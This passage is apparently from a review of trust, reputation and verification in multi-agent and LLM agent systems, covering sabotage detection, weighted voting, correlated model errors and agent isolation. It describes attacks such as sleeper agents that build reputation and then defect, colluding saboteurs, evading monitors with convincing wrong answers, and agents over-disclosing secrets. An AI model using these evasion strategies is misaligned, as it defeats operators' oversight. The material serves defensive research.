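Being able to undo a mistake lowers the threshold too. If a backup can recover 95 of the 99, the remaining loss is 4 and the threshold is 0.80, which an agent reaches after three successes and no failures.

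### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues use the same two properties, which they call verifiability and reversibility, to decide how much authority an agent should get. Their February 2026 framework is a proposal and leaves the numbers to designers. If a task is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof, the trustor hardly needs to trust the agent. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision. If a result is too subjective or expensive to check, they recommend dividing the task until someone can check each part.

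Drafting an email is reversible, while sending it, making a financial trade or deleting a database is not. An agent needs more authority to take an irreversible step. If a reversible subtask fails, the system can automatically reassign it to another agent, but if an irreversible and important one fails, the system should stop the work or call a person.

For routine, low-stakes work, an agent could hold standing permissions if it belongs to a certain organisation, has a safety certificate, or has a reputation score above some threshold. In areas such as healthcare, Tomašev and colleagues would give even an agent with a high reputation score access only when a task requires it and withdraw that access when the task ends, sometimes with a person approving each grant.

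An agent that passes on part of a task should also pass on only the permissions that part requires, which can be as narrow as read-only access to certain rows of a database. An agent may be competent at its own work but a poor judge of other agents. In that case, an outside verifier would have to approve the handover.

If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic circuit breaker would cancel the agent's permissions and any it had passed on. This limits the damage from a compromised agent, but if attackers can lower an honest agent's reputation with false reports, they could also use the circuit breaker to shut down every agent working under it.

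Existing login systems handle such changes badly. Many applications use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account through a digital token. Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, although an agent may find new ways to do its task or hand part of it to another agent. For example, if a developer's coding agent asks a ticketing agent for help, the system needs several tokens nested inside one another.

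The proposed alternative stores each delegation as a link in a graph and checks the whole chain whenever an agent makes a request. A link can carry conditions, such as expiring in ten seconds or working only on secure hardware, and each link must cover a narrower range of resources than the one before it. The system applies these rules on top of the organisation's existing ones. A minimum trust score could be another condition, so that a drop in the score would take effect at the agent's next request.

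### Fewer duplicate jobs in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects have long experience relaxing checks. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares several ways to detect volunteers who return false results.

SETI@home originally used voting, in which the server repeats every job until enough answers match. With *spot-checking*, the server checks only a random share q of the results. If it catches a volunteer cheating, it throws out all of that volunteer's results and bans the volunteer.

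A saboteur can cheat rarely to avoid detection, but then it also does less damage. If it cheats on a share s of its n jobs, it escapes every check with a probability of about e^(−qsn). The damage is proportional to s × e^(−qsn), which is greatest when s = 1/(qn). If a share f of volunteers are saboteurs, the share of wrong results that the server accepts is therefore at most about:

f/((1 − f) × q × n × e)

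Suppose a fifth of volunteers are saboteurs, each does 50 jobs, and the server checks 10% of results. A saboteur does the most damage by cheating on one job in five, and at most 1.8% of accepted results are wrong. The checks add only about 11% to the running time. But this protection depends on the ban. If saboteurs can leave after ten jobs and return under new names, each identity faces only one check on average, and Sarmenta's limit rises to 20%, which is no better than having no checks.

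Sarmenta's third method, *credibility-based fault tolerance*, combines voting with spot-checking. The server estimates the probability that a result is correct from how many volunteers agree on it and how many spot-checks they have passed. It repeats the job until this probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the estimates are right, a threshold of 0.999 means that on average at most one accepted result in a thousand is wrong.

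Trust saves work by reducing the number of volunteers who have to agree on an answer. Suppose volunteers' errors are independent and, to be cautious, that all wrong answers look the same. If two volunteers who are each right 90% of the time agree, the odds that their answer is correct are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1. For the probability to exceed 0.999, the odds have to exceed 999 to 1, so four such volunteers would have to agree. Two who are right 99% of the time would be enough, and one who is right 99.95% of the time would need no confirmation.

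Sarmenta simulated 200 volunteers, a fifth of them saboteurs. Voting alone would have taken more than 32 times the work to reduce errors to one in a million, while the credibility method took about 3 times. But each saboteur in the simulation cheated at random at a constant rate. A volunteer that worked honestly until it had earned credibility would be rated more credible than it deserved.

SETI@home later adopted a simpler rule, which *BOINC* calls adaptive replication, that exempts proven machines from most double-checking. As a machine's run of validated results grows, the share of its jobs that the server duplicates approaches zero, so the machines with the longest records can also do the most damage before the server notices a change. If the server duplicates 1% of a machine's jobs and the machine starts returning only wrong answers, the server will accept an average of 99 wrong answers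 before the first check.

Duplication also fails when a cheat can guess the answer. Most large numbers are not prime, for example, so a volunteer who always answered "not prime" would usually agree with an honest one. To prevent this, projects can require volunteers to return some intermediate results too.

### Kantert's rendering experiment

Kantert (2018), in *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, tested how much reputation could reduce the work when computers share the job of rendering films. He compared his approach with BURP, a rendering project based on BOINC that sent each frame to two randomly chosen workers and, if their results differed, discarded both results and chose two more workers.

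In Kantert's system, the number of copies depended on each worker's reputation, which ran from 0 to 1:

copies = 1.1 × reputation + 3 × (1 − reputation)

A worker with a reputation of 0.6 therefore required 1.86 copies on average. The system rounded this randomly, making two copies 86% of the time and one copy otherwise. It also tried to arrange groups so that untrusted workers could not outvote trusted ones. The experiments used 100 workers and 30 films of 1,000 frames each.

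| Attackers among 100 workers | Frames per second, BURP | Frames per second, Kantert's system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 72.2 | 81% |
| 20 acting separately | 26.7 | 56.8 | 113% |
| 20 colluding | 27.9 | 56.4 | 102% |

In the summary, Kantert gives the gain without attackers as about 90%, but the measurements show 81%. Kantert also acknowledges that BURP was poorly optimised, and expects a carefully tuned fixed system to do slightly better than the reputation-based one when nobody attacks.

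Colluding attackers are harder to handle because they return identical wrong frames, which can win a vote. When the system could create up to five copies of work assigned to workers with poor reputations, almost all accepted frames were correct as long as attackers were no more than half the workers. At 60%, attackers won the votes and the reputations reversed, with attackers averaging 0.76 and honest workers 0.24.

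Relying on reputation was a disadvantage when attackers behaved well at first. In one test with the original limits, 20 colluding workers returned correct frames for 60 seconds and then switched to false ones. The share of correct frames fell to about 85% and took 1,400 seconds to recover. BURP, which did not use reputation, averaged 96% because it accepted a false frame only when both randomly chosen workers were attackers. Requiring at least two copies of every frame reduced the recovery time to 300 seconds but lost much of the saving.

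When the attackers alternated between 60 seconds of good work and 60 seconds of false results, Kantert's system again did worse than BURP. During attacks, 80% to 85% of its frames were correct, compared with 95% for BURP. Kantert suggests that once the system identifies an attacker, it should redo all of that attacker's work. This is possible for film frames because the results are still available and the film can be delayed, but an email or a payment may cause harm before the attacker is identified.

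### The Trust Paradox study

Language-model agents may also relax their own checks when they trust whoever is asking. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 1,488 exchanges in which one agent made a request to another that held confidential information. For instance, a project manager might ask about staff costs to prepare a budget. The total payroll would be enough, so adding each employee's name and salary would be *over-exposure*, which means revealing more than the task requires.

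The researchers wrote 19 scenarios set in companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. They set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, without basing these levels on a record of past dealings. In one prompt, for example, they told a manager either that it did not trust a client at all or that it trusted the client very much.

They also tested two defences on two of the four models. One split each secret among several agents so no single agent could reveal it. The other added a guardian agent that coached the agent holding the information and reviewed its messages before it sent them. The table shows how often over-exposure occurred in AgentScope, the main software framework in the study.

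| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Over-exposure rose with trust in all four models. It also varied with the software framework. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12% of exchanges under AgentScope and 38% under AutoGen.

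Part of the effect was built into the experiment. Xu and colleagues told the agents whom to trust, but a higher trust level also loosened the rules for disclosing information and increased the amount of detail in an answer. The results therefore show what happens when a designer ties disclosure rules to trust, but not how much more a model would disclose to a trusted agent if the rules stayed the same.

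Some of the disclosures may also have been reasonable. In one scenario, a gold company's warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the door code to help save the gold. Under the strictest version of the measure, sharing any sensitive information counts as over-exposure, even when it might be the best choice. Across the study, over-exposure occurred in 41% of cases involving emergencies and requests outside an agent's normal duties, compared with 20% of impersonation attempts, which were easier to recognise.

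Xu and colleagues also report that trust helped agents complete their tasks, which is why they call the result a paradox. But the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates, so these figures cannot serve as separate evidence of a benefit.

Both defences worked best at high trust, and both added messages and delay. Splitting secrets made over-exposure more common at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages between agents, which contained no personal information but still counted as over-exposure under their strict measure. If those cases matter, splitting secrets can do more harm than good. For DeepSeek, it raised the over-exposure rate by 9 percentage points at the lowest trust level and lowered it by 11 at the highest. In a system with only these two levels, it would reduce total over-exposure only if more than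 45% of exchanges took place at high trust.

The guardian lowered DeepSeek's over-disclosure rate at every trust level, but raised Llama-3-8B's from 5% to 9% at low trust. Even with a defence in place, at least 36% of high-trust exchanges revealed too much. A simpler precaution is to decide what information a task requires without considering trust. For example, the payroll total is enough for a budget no matter which agent asks for it.

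### Trust-Gated Capability Control

Nipu and colleagues designed Trust-Gated Capability Control in response to the Trust Paradox study. They object to systems such as DynaTrust that keep one score per agent, because an agent can be cooperative and still be wrong about the facts. Their controller combines several scores in five steps.

**1. Each kind of trust has its own score.** The controller keeps five scores, which the paper calls layers. The *epistemic* layer covers whether the agent's claims are accurate and its confidence is justified. The others cover its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, how it treats other agents, and whether it follows the institution's rules. Each layer has its own check, and the controller updates each score using a forgetting factor and a failure penalty.

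**2. Lower the scores that depend on a weak layer.** An agent that gets its facts wrong cannot be fully reliable in other ways, however cooperative it is. The controller therefore multiplies each score by a factor for every layer it depends on:

factor = 1 − coupling × (1 − score of the layer it depends on)

The designer sets the coupling to a value from 0 (no dependence) to 1. With a coupling of 0.5 and an epistemic score of 0.75, a behavioural score of 0.80 becomes 0.70. If the epistemic score falls to 0.13, the behavioural score becomes 0.45, even if the agent's behaviour has not changed.

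**3. Combine the five scores.** The controller calculates a weighted average that gives special emphasis to low scores:

combined score = (α₁T₁ᵖ + α₂T₂ᵖ + … + α₅T₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

T₁ to T₅ are the scores after step 2, the weights α add up to 1, and p is a negative number the designer chooses. Suppose the weights are equal, four scores are 0.80 and the fifth is 0.13. An ordinary average would be 0.67, which hides the weak layer. With p = −1 the combined score is 0.39, and with p = −6 it is 0.17.

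When something goes wrong, the controller gives more weight to the layer that caused it. Someone first has to identify that layer, which may be as hard as finding who made an error in a delegation chain.

Each permission has a threshold for the combined score and can have separate thresholds for particular layers. An agent must meet all of them to receive the permission. The controller repeats the test at every step and withdraws the permission if any of these scores falls below its threshold.

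Nipu and colleagues tested the controller in 400 simulated runs with a single sleeper agent. For the first 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of the checks in every layer. Then its epistemic reliability fell to 30%, while it still passed 93% of behavioural checks. With p = −6 and a threshold of 0.55, the controller withdrew the permission after an average of 3.1 steps, whereas a controller that used only behavioural checks would never have withdrawn it.

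That speed is surprising, because the epistemic score falls slowly. By the paper's formula, it would drop from 0.75 to about 0.68 in three steps and take about ten steps to fall below 0.55. The combined score cannot be lower than the lowest of the five scores after step 2. So in a typical run, the coupling must have brought the combined score close to the threshold while the agent was still reliable.

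The controller could also cut off a good agent. Two failed epistemic checks in a row would lower the epistemic score to 0.68 as well, and an agent that passes 90% of its checks will fail two in a row about once every 110 steps. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often reliable agents lost the permission.

The coupling can also penalise good agents permanently. With a failure penalty of 3, an agent that passes 90% of the checks in every layer scores 0.75 in each before coupling. If every layer depends on all the layers before it with a coupling of only 0.3, the agent's score in the fifth layer falls to 0.55, or to 0.24 with a coupling of 1.

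### Testing the guarantee

Nipu and colleagues prove that high scores in other layers cannot hide a sufficiently low epistemic score. If the other four layers all depend on the epistemic one, the combined score is never more than:

slack factor × epistemic score

where the slack factor is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/p. The controller must therefore refuse any permission whose threshold is above this limit.

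How much protection this gives depends on p. With p = −6 and a smallest weight of 0.2, the slack factor is 1.31, so an epistemic score of 0.13 limits the combined score to at most 0.17. With p = −1 and the same weight, the slack factor is 5 and the limit rises to 0.65, so the proof does not rule out granting a permission with a threshold of 0.55. With this p, an epistemic score above 0.2 puts the limit above 1, where it no longer restricts the combined score.

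The limit is often looser than the actual score, which was 0.39 in the earlier example with p = −1. But step 4 can weaken the guarantee further, because the smallest weight shrinks as the controller shifts weight to one layer. If that weight reaches 0.01, the slack factor rises to 2.15 for p = −6 and to 100 for p = −1.

A designer can avoid the slack factor by using the separate thresholds in step 5. If a permission requires an epistemic score of at least 0.55, the controller denies it to any agent with a lower score, regardless of p and the weights.

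Both versions of the rule rely on the epistemic check to detect problems. Nipu and colleagues state this assumption, and the simulation builds it in by making the sleeper fail 70% of its epistemic checks. Suppose instead that the check passes every correct answer but also 90% of wrong ones because they sound convincing. An agent that is right 30% of the time would then pass 93% of its checks (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9). Its epistemic score would settle at 0.82, higher than the 0.75 of the reliable agent in the simulation, and the controller would leave its permissions in place.

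A subverted agent could also answer every question accurately, stay polite and keep to its role until it sends a large payment to the wrong account. Withdrawing its permission three steps later would not recover the money, so a person or an independent program has to check a payment like that before it goes out.

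## Weighting agents' answers in a joint decision

When several agents answer the same question, a trustor can put their answers to a vote. In an equal vote, every agent has the same influence. In a weighted vote, the trustor gives each agent a weight that depends on its trust score, adds up the weights behind each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and both seem equally likely before anyone votes. An agent of reliability r votes yes. It would do this with probability r if the true answer were yes and 1 − r if it were no, so its vote multiplies the odds of yes by r/(1 − r). A no vote divides the odds by the same amount. If the agents' errors are independent, the trustor can apply these factors one after another. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight:

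weight = log(r/(1 − r))

The total for yes is higher exactly when yes is more likely to be true, so no other rule can be right more often. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

Suppose three agents have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so their votes change the odds by factors of 9, 1.5 and 1.5. If the first agent says yes and the other two say no, the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 in favour of yes. The first agent therefore always prevails, and the group is right 90% of the time. In an equal vote any two agents win, and the group is right only 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36). Using the trust scores as weights would not help, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9 and the two weaker agents could still outvote the first.

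The trustor has to estimate r from an agent's record. An agent with three successes in three tasks has an observed rate of 1, which gives it an infinite weight and lets it overrule everyone else. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the observed rate minus 0.5. The beta score also avoids infinite weights, because it makes the weight log((s + 1)/(f + 1)) after s successes and f failures. Three successes with no failures then give log 4, while 18 successes in 20 tasks give log 6.3. A newcomer gets log 1, or zero, so an attacker gains no votes by registering new identities.

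An agent that is right less than half the time has a negative weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that this amounts to reversing its vote. Reversal is useful if the agent is consistently wrong, but a malicious agent that knows the rule can start telling the truth so that its correct votes count against the right answer.

With more than two possible answers, an agent can be wrong most of the time and still be informative. If there are m answers and an agent's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, its weight becomes log((m − 1)r/(1 − r)). An agent that is right 40% of the time on questions with four possible answers gets a weight of log 2, whereas the formula for two answers would give it a negative weight.

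### When the strongest agent turns

If the agent with a reliability of 0.9 starts giving the wrong answer every time, the weighted vote is never right, but an equal vote is still right whenever both other agents are right, which happens 36% of the time.

The other two can outvote the first agent only after its score falls below 0.69. Under the beta model, this takes six more failures if the agent had 18 successes in 20 tasks, and sixty if it had 180 in 200. The trustor must also be able to learn that those sixty decisions were wrong.

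The weighted vote is still more accurate on average unless the first agent is hostile in more than 23% of decisions. But an attacker would attack the decisions that matter most, so the trustor may not care about average accuracy.

A designer can limit the damage by capping the weight of any one agent's vote. With three agents this achieves nothing, because any cap low enough to let the other two outvote the first gives the same result as equal votes. Larger groups have more room for compromise. The table shows a group with one agent of reliability 0.9 and eight agents of reliability 0.6 that have one vote each.

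| Votes for the strongest agent | Group accuracy when it is reliable | Group accuracy when it always lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal vote) | 80% | 59% |
| 3 (capped) | 89% | 32% |
| 5.4 (log-odds) | 90% | 11% |

The cap of three votes costs less than two percentage points in normal use and triples the group's accuracy after the agent turns.

### Learning whom to ignore

Before language-model teams became common, *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) had simple agents learn by trial and error whom to listen to. The main experiments put 16 agents on a grid. Each started with a value of 0 or 1, where 1 was correct. In every round, an agent picked at random from its own value and those of the neighbours it trusted. Unreliable agents always sent 0. A reliable agent could start or stop trusting one neighbour each round, and received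 a reward of +1 if it and all its neighbours held 1, or −1 otherwise.

After 20,000 training runs, more of the reliable agents held the correct value than when all agents trusted one another. But they also distrusted many of their reliable neighbours and often kept their own values. The reward may be partly responsible. Under Fung and colleagues' definition, an agent next to an unreliable one can never earn +1, because that neighbour always holds 0. The agent therefore cannot learn from the reward which neighbour to ignore.

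### Credibility scores in language-model teams

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested credibility scores in teams where most members were hostile. The main experiments used five agents running the same small model (Llama 3.2, Mistral or Qwen2.5). Two agents tried to answer correctly, and three had instructions to introduce subtle errors. After a discussion, a coordinator read the agents' answers and credibility scores and wrote the team's answer.

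Every agent starts with a score of 0.5. After each question a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1. It also reads the discussion and estimates how much each agent contributed. The update is:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

where η sets how fast scores change. With η at 0.2, an agent with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.6 to a completely wrong answer drops to 0.44. An agent that had no influence on the answer keeps its score, so an honest agent loses nothing when the others outvote it.

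If the agents don't talk to one another, the system can divide the credit with *Shapley values* instead. An agent's Shapley value is the change in the team's reward when its answer is added, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. To calculate this, the system has to evaluate every team the agents could form. Five agents can form 31 teams, and each additional agent roughly doubles the number.

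Giving the coordinator the credibility scores raised accuracy in all but one of the reported comparisons, by 5 to 51 percentage points. The 51-point gain started from an extremely low baseline, since the Llama coordinator's accuracy on research questions was 1% without the scores and 52% with them. On maths and statistics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile.

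Credibility scoring did better than a plain majority vote on the maths and statistics questions but worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the worse result on GSM8K to errors in dividing credit for long calculations. The majority vote could still give the right answer when most agents were hostile, because hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion.

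The system depends heavily on its judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini judged poorly. The scored team got at most 16% right, compared with 32% for a single Llama agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator with a stronger judge might get better results by giving that judge the task directly.

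### Judging peers from past exchanges

An agent can also judge its peers without a central score. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether small models learn to do this from ordinary training. The models received five earlier questions answered by two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and then a new question with both peers' answers and reasoning.

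After training, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 86.5% of maths problems correctly. When the peers swapped behaviour on the final question, its accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The model had evidently learned to judge the peers' current reasoning and mostly ignore their records. Its accuracy fell to 48.7% when both peers were wrong, so it still relied on them for the answer.

Epistemic Context Learning makes the agent use the record of past exchanges by splitting the task into two steps. The agent first sees only this record and uses it to write a profile of each peer. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and the profiles it wrote, but not the record. As Zhou and colleagues define it, the record doesn't include the correct answers, so the agent has to work out which peers were right.

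In one test, an agent had four peers. One always answered correctly, and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. On 90 general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% alone. It scored 84.4% when it saw the peers' final answers without their history, and 97.8% when it also used their past exchanges to name the most reliable peer.

In the test, the peer with the best record always answered the new question correctly. When the researchers made that peer answer wrongly, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The method therefore has the same weakness as log-odds voting, and Zhou and colleagues warn about relying on a peer that an attacker later compromises. The small Qwen model was less affected by the change because it had hardly used the record.

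### MiniRep

*MiniRep* tries to reduce this weakness by checking each new answer as well as the record of the agent that gave it. In its example, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven find the right point, (3, −1), but three with excellent records submit (3, 1). If those three score 0.95 and the others 0.7, the two-way log-odds weights total 8.8 for the wrong answer and 5.9 for the right one.

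The researchers tested seven attacks. In three, malicious agents coordinate on a single task by all submitting the same random wrong answer, searching for the wrong answer most likely to sway the result, or giving different arguments for one false conclusion. In two others, they behave well until they have a good reputation, and then either all of them or only a chosen few attack every task. The remaining two attacks change one arithmetic operation or one boundary value in an otherwise honest answer.

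MiniRep scores the quality of each answer based on its agreement with the other answers and a small language model's assessment of its content. A separate classifier checks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions. MiniRep uses these results to adjust each agent's historical weight, and limits the combined weight of agents that run the same model. It then selects seven of the ten agents and combines their answers. Afterwards, it updates its records of each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behaviour.

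In the experiments, three of the ten agents were malicious. The experiments used 100 tasks each in maths, programming and labelling the emotions in a text, and tested 112 combinations of attack and team on each set. The seven rival methods included an equal vote, EigenTrust and the beta model.

| Task and measure | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
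|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, accuracy | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming, tasks solved | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Emotions, exact matches | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

MiniRep's lead in maths was about 7.5 points with or without an attack, so much of it probably comes from spotting wrong answers in general rather than from resisting attackers. The rival methods had no access to checks on the current answer, so the comparison does not show how much reputation contributed. Without an attack, the equal vote, which ignores reputation, was the best rival on three of the four measures.

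MiniRep had only a small advantage against agents that first built up a reputation. In eight programming tests of this kind, it beat the best rival five times, tied twice and lost once, with differences of one to three tasks out of 100. All the experiments used stored answers and skipped the debate, so they didn't test whether malicious agents could persuade honest ones. MiniRep also requires information about which agents run the same model, and this may be impossible to verify in an open system.

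### How often models make the same mistake

Log-odds voting assumes that agents make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

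Statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many independent votes a group of k correlated voters is worth:

independent votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × c)

If the errors of n voters have an average pairwise correlation of c, their votes are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding models could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

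Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers. The problem also affects numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones.

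*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in that study and in Kohli's.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
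| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because an operator needs an answer key to identify the best model. Weighting votes by measured accuracy also requires an answer key, but it only raised the first result in the table from 72.0% to 72.2% and left Kohli's other three results unchanged.

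If every model is wrong, no choice of weights can select the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found 17 that all of them got wrong, so a vote among those models could be right at most 94.8% of the time. The correlations between pairs of models had implied that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%.

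### Choosing models that fail differently

Combining models works better when they make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that errors in its mixed committees were independent enough for majority voting to work in practice.

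Buying models from different companies is not a dependable way to get this diversity. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, the share of false claims that both accept is:

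e₁e₂ + c × √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% of false claims when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the correlation is 0.26, and 9.8% when it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. In their measurements, pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance by less than in this example, from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, shared acceptance rose slightly.

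Copies of one model are the extreme case. Suppose four copies with a reliability of 0.7 always give the same answer, and a fifth agent, a different model, has a reliability of 0.8. Under the log-odds rule, the copies have a combined weight of 3.4 against the fifth agent's 1.4. The copies therefore always win, and the group is right 70% of the time, although the fifth agent alone would be right 80% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes that each family of models vote internally and then cast a single vote. According to its analysis, this helps when families differ in size, each family is usually right, and errors are more similar within families than between them.

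### Scores that reward agreement

Shared errors also corrupt trust scores if the system counts agreement with the majority as success. Suppose A and B are copies of a model that is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, while C is independent and right 90% of the time. A and B always form the majority, so both get a perfect score. C agrees with them only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the best agent gets the lowest score. More questions would only increase the statistical confidence in this ranking, and weighted voting would give A and B even more influence.

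Replacing the majority with a single judge leaves the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated less accurate models, particularly those from their own company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge that gets a question wrong cannot give credit for the right answer.

Some methods try to infer voters' reliability from their agreement, without an answer key. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, estimates each voter's error rates from all the votes, but it assumes that voters' errors are independent. In Kohli's tests, the method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%.

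Gorbett and colleagues offer a more limited test that doesn't need this assumption. An operator asks two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both say only that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent, so the test doesn't detect their error.

An operator needs some questions with known answers to catch such errors, and can use the same questions to check whether voting is worthwhile. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so always picking a right answer when there was one would have beaten the best model by about eight points. The majority vote did six points worse than that model. An operator who had graded the models on sample questions would have known to use the best model alone.

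## Isolating unreliable agents and letting them back

An open system has no single owner who can switch off a bad agent, so the other agents have to isolate it by refusing to deal with it. In papers published between 2010 and 2018, researchers in Hanover and Augsburg studied how this works and how it can go wrong. Their main test case was the *Trusted Desktop Grid*, a simulated network in which agents compute jobs for one another. The film-rendering system that Kantert tested ran on it.

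An agent joins the grid to finish its own jobs sooner. Its *speedup* is the time a job would take alone divided by the time it takes with help, so a job that takes an hour alone and ten minutes with help has a speedup of 6. A job is complete only when its last part arrives, so one slow or dishonest worker can delay the whole job. An agent leaves if its speedup drops below 1, because it would finish sooner alone.

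Kantert describes five types of agent:

| Type | Response to a request for work |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | Accepts if the requester has a good reputation and there is time |
| Free-rider | Always refuses, but keeps sending out its own jobs |
| Egoist | Accepts, then returns a fake result |
| Cunning | Behaves well at first and badly later |
| Altruistic | Always accepts |

Altruistic agents make isolation harder, because they go on working for free-riders after everyone else has stopped.

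### Isolation without a central decision

After each interaction, agents rate one another between −1 and 1. Finishing a job earns a good rating, while refusing or cancelling one earns a bad rating. The first version of the grid used an agent's average rating as its reputation, which discouraged useful work. An agent with three ratings of 1 would have a perfect reputation, but doing three less important jobs rated 0.5 each would lower it to 0.75.

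Kantert replaced the average with:

reputation = (good − bad)/(good + bad)

Here "good" and "bad" are running totals of the two kinds of rating, and a forgetting factor shrinks both totals at each update. A small good rating can no longer lower a reputation. In a simulation where 100 attackers joined 100 well-behaved agents, the well-behaved agents' average reputation was 0.59 under the old rule and 0.99 under the new one. The attackers averaged about −0.75 under both rules.

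Each agent prefers partners whose reputation is above a certain threshold and deals with those between 0 and the threshold only if it can find nobody better. It refuses to work for any agent whose reputation is below 0. Because the agents follow similar rules and see similar ratings, a free-rider soon finds nobody to compute its jobs, even though no agent announces a ban. The reliable agents end up dealing mainly with one another. Researchers call this group an *implicit trust community* because it has no list of members and no leader.

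Steghöfer, Nafz and colleagues (2010), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Trusted Communities*, used logic to check whether such local rules really exclude free-riders. In their version, an agent's score is α × good experiences − (1 − α) × bad experiences, where the designer chooses α. They sketched a proof that a free-rider's score never rises and keeps falling, provided that other agents still occasionally ask it for work, because otherwise those agents would collect no further evidence about it.

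Implicit communities have two main weaknesses. Each agent has to find out about an attacker separately, so isolating a large group of attackers takes a long time. Attackers can also give one another enough fake good ratings to outweigh the bad ones they deserve.

### Communities with an elected manager

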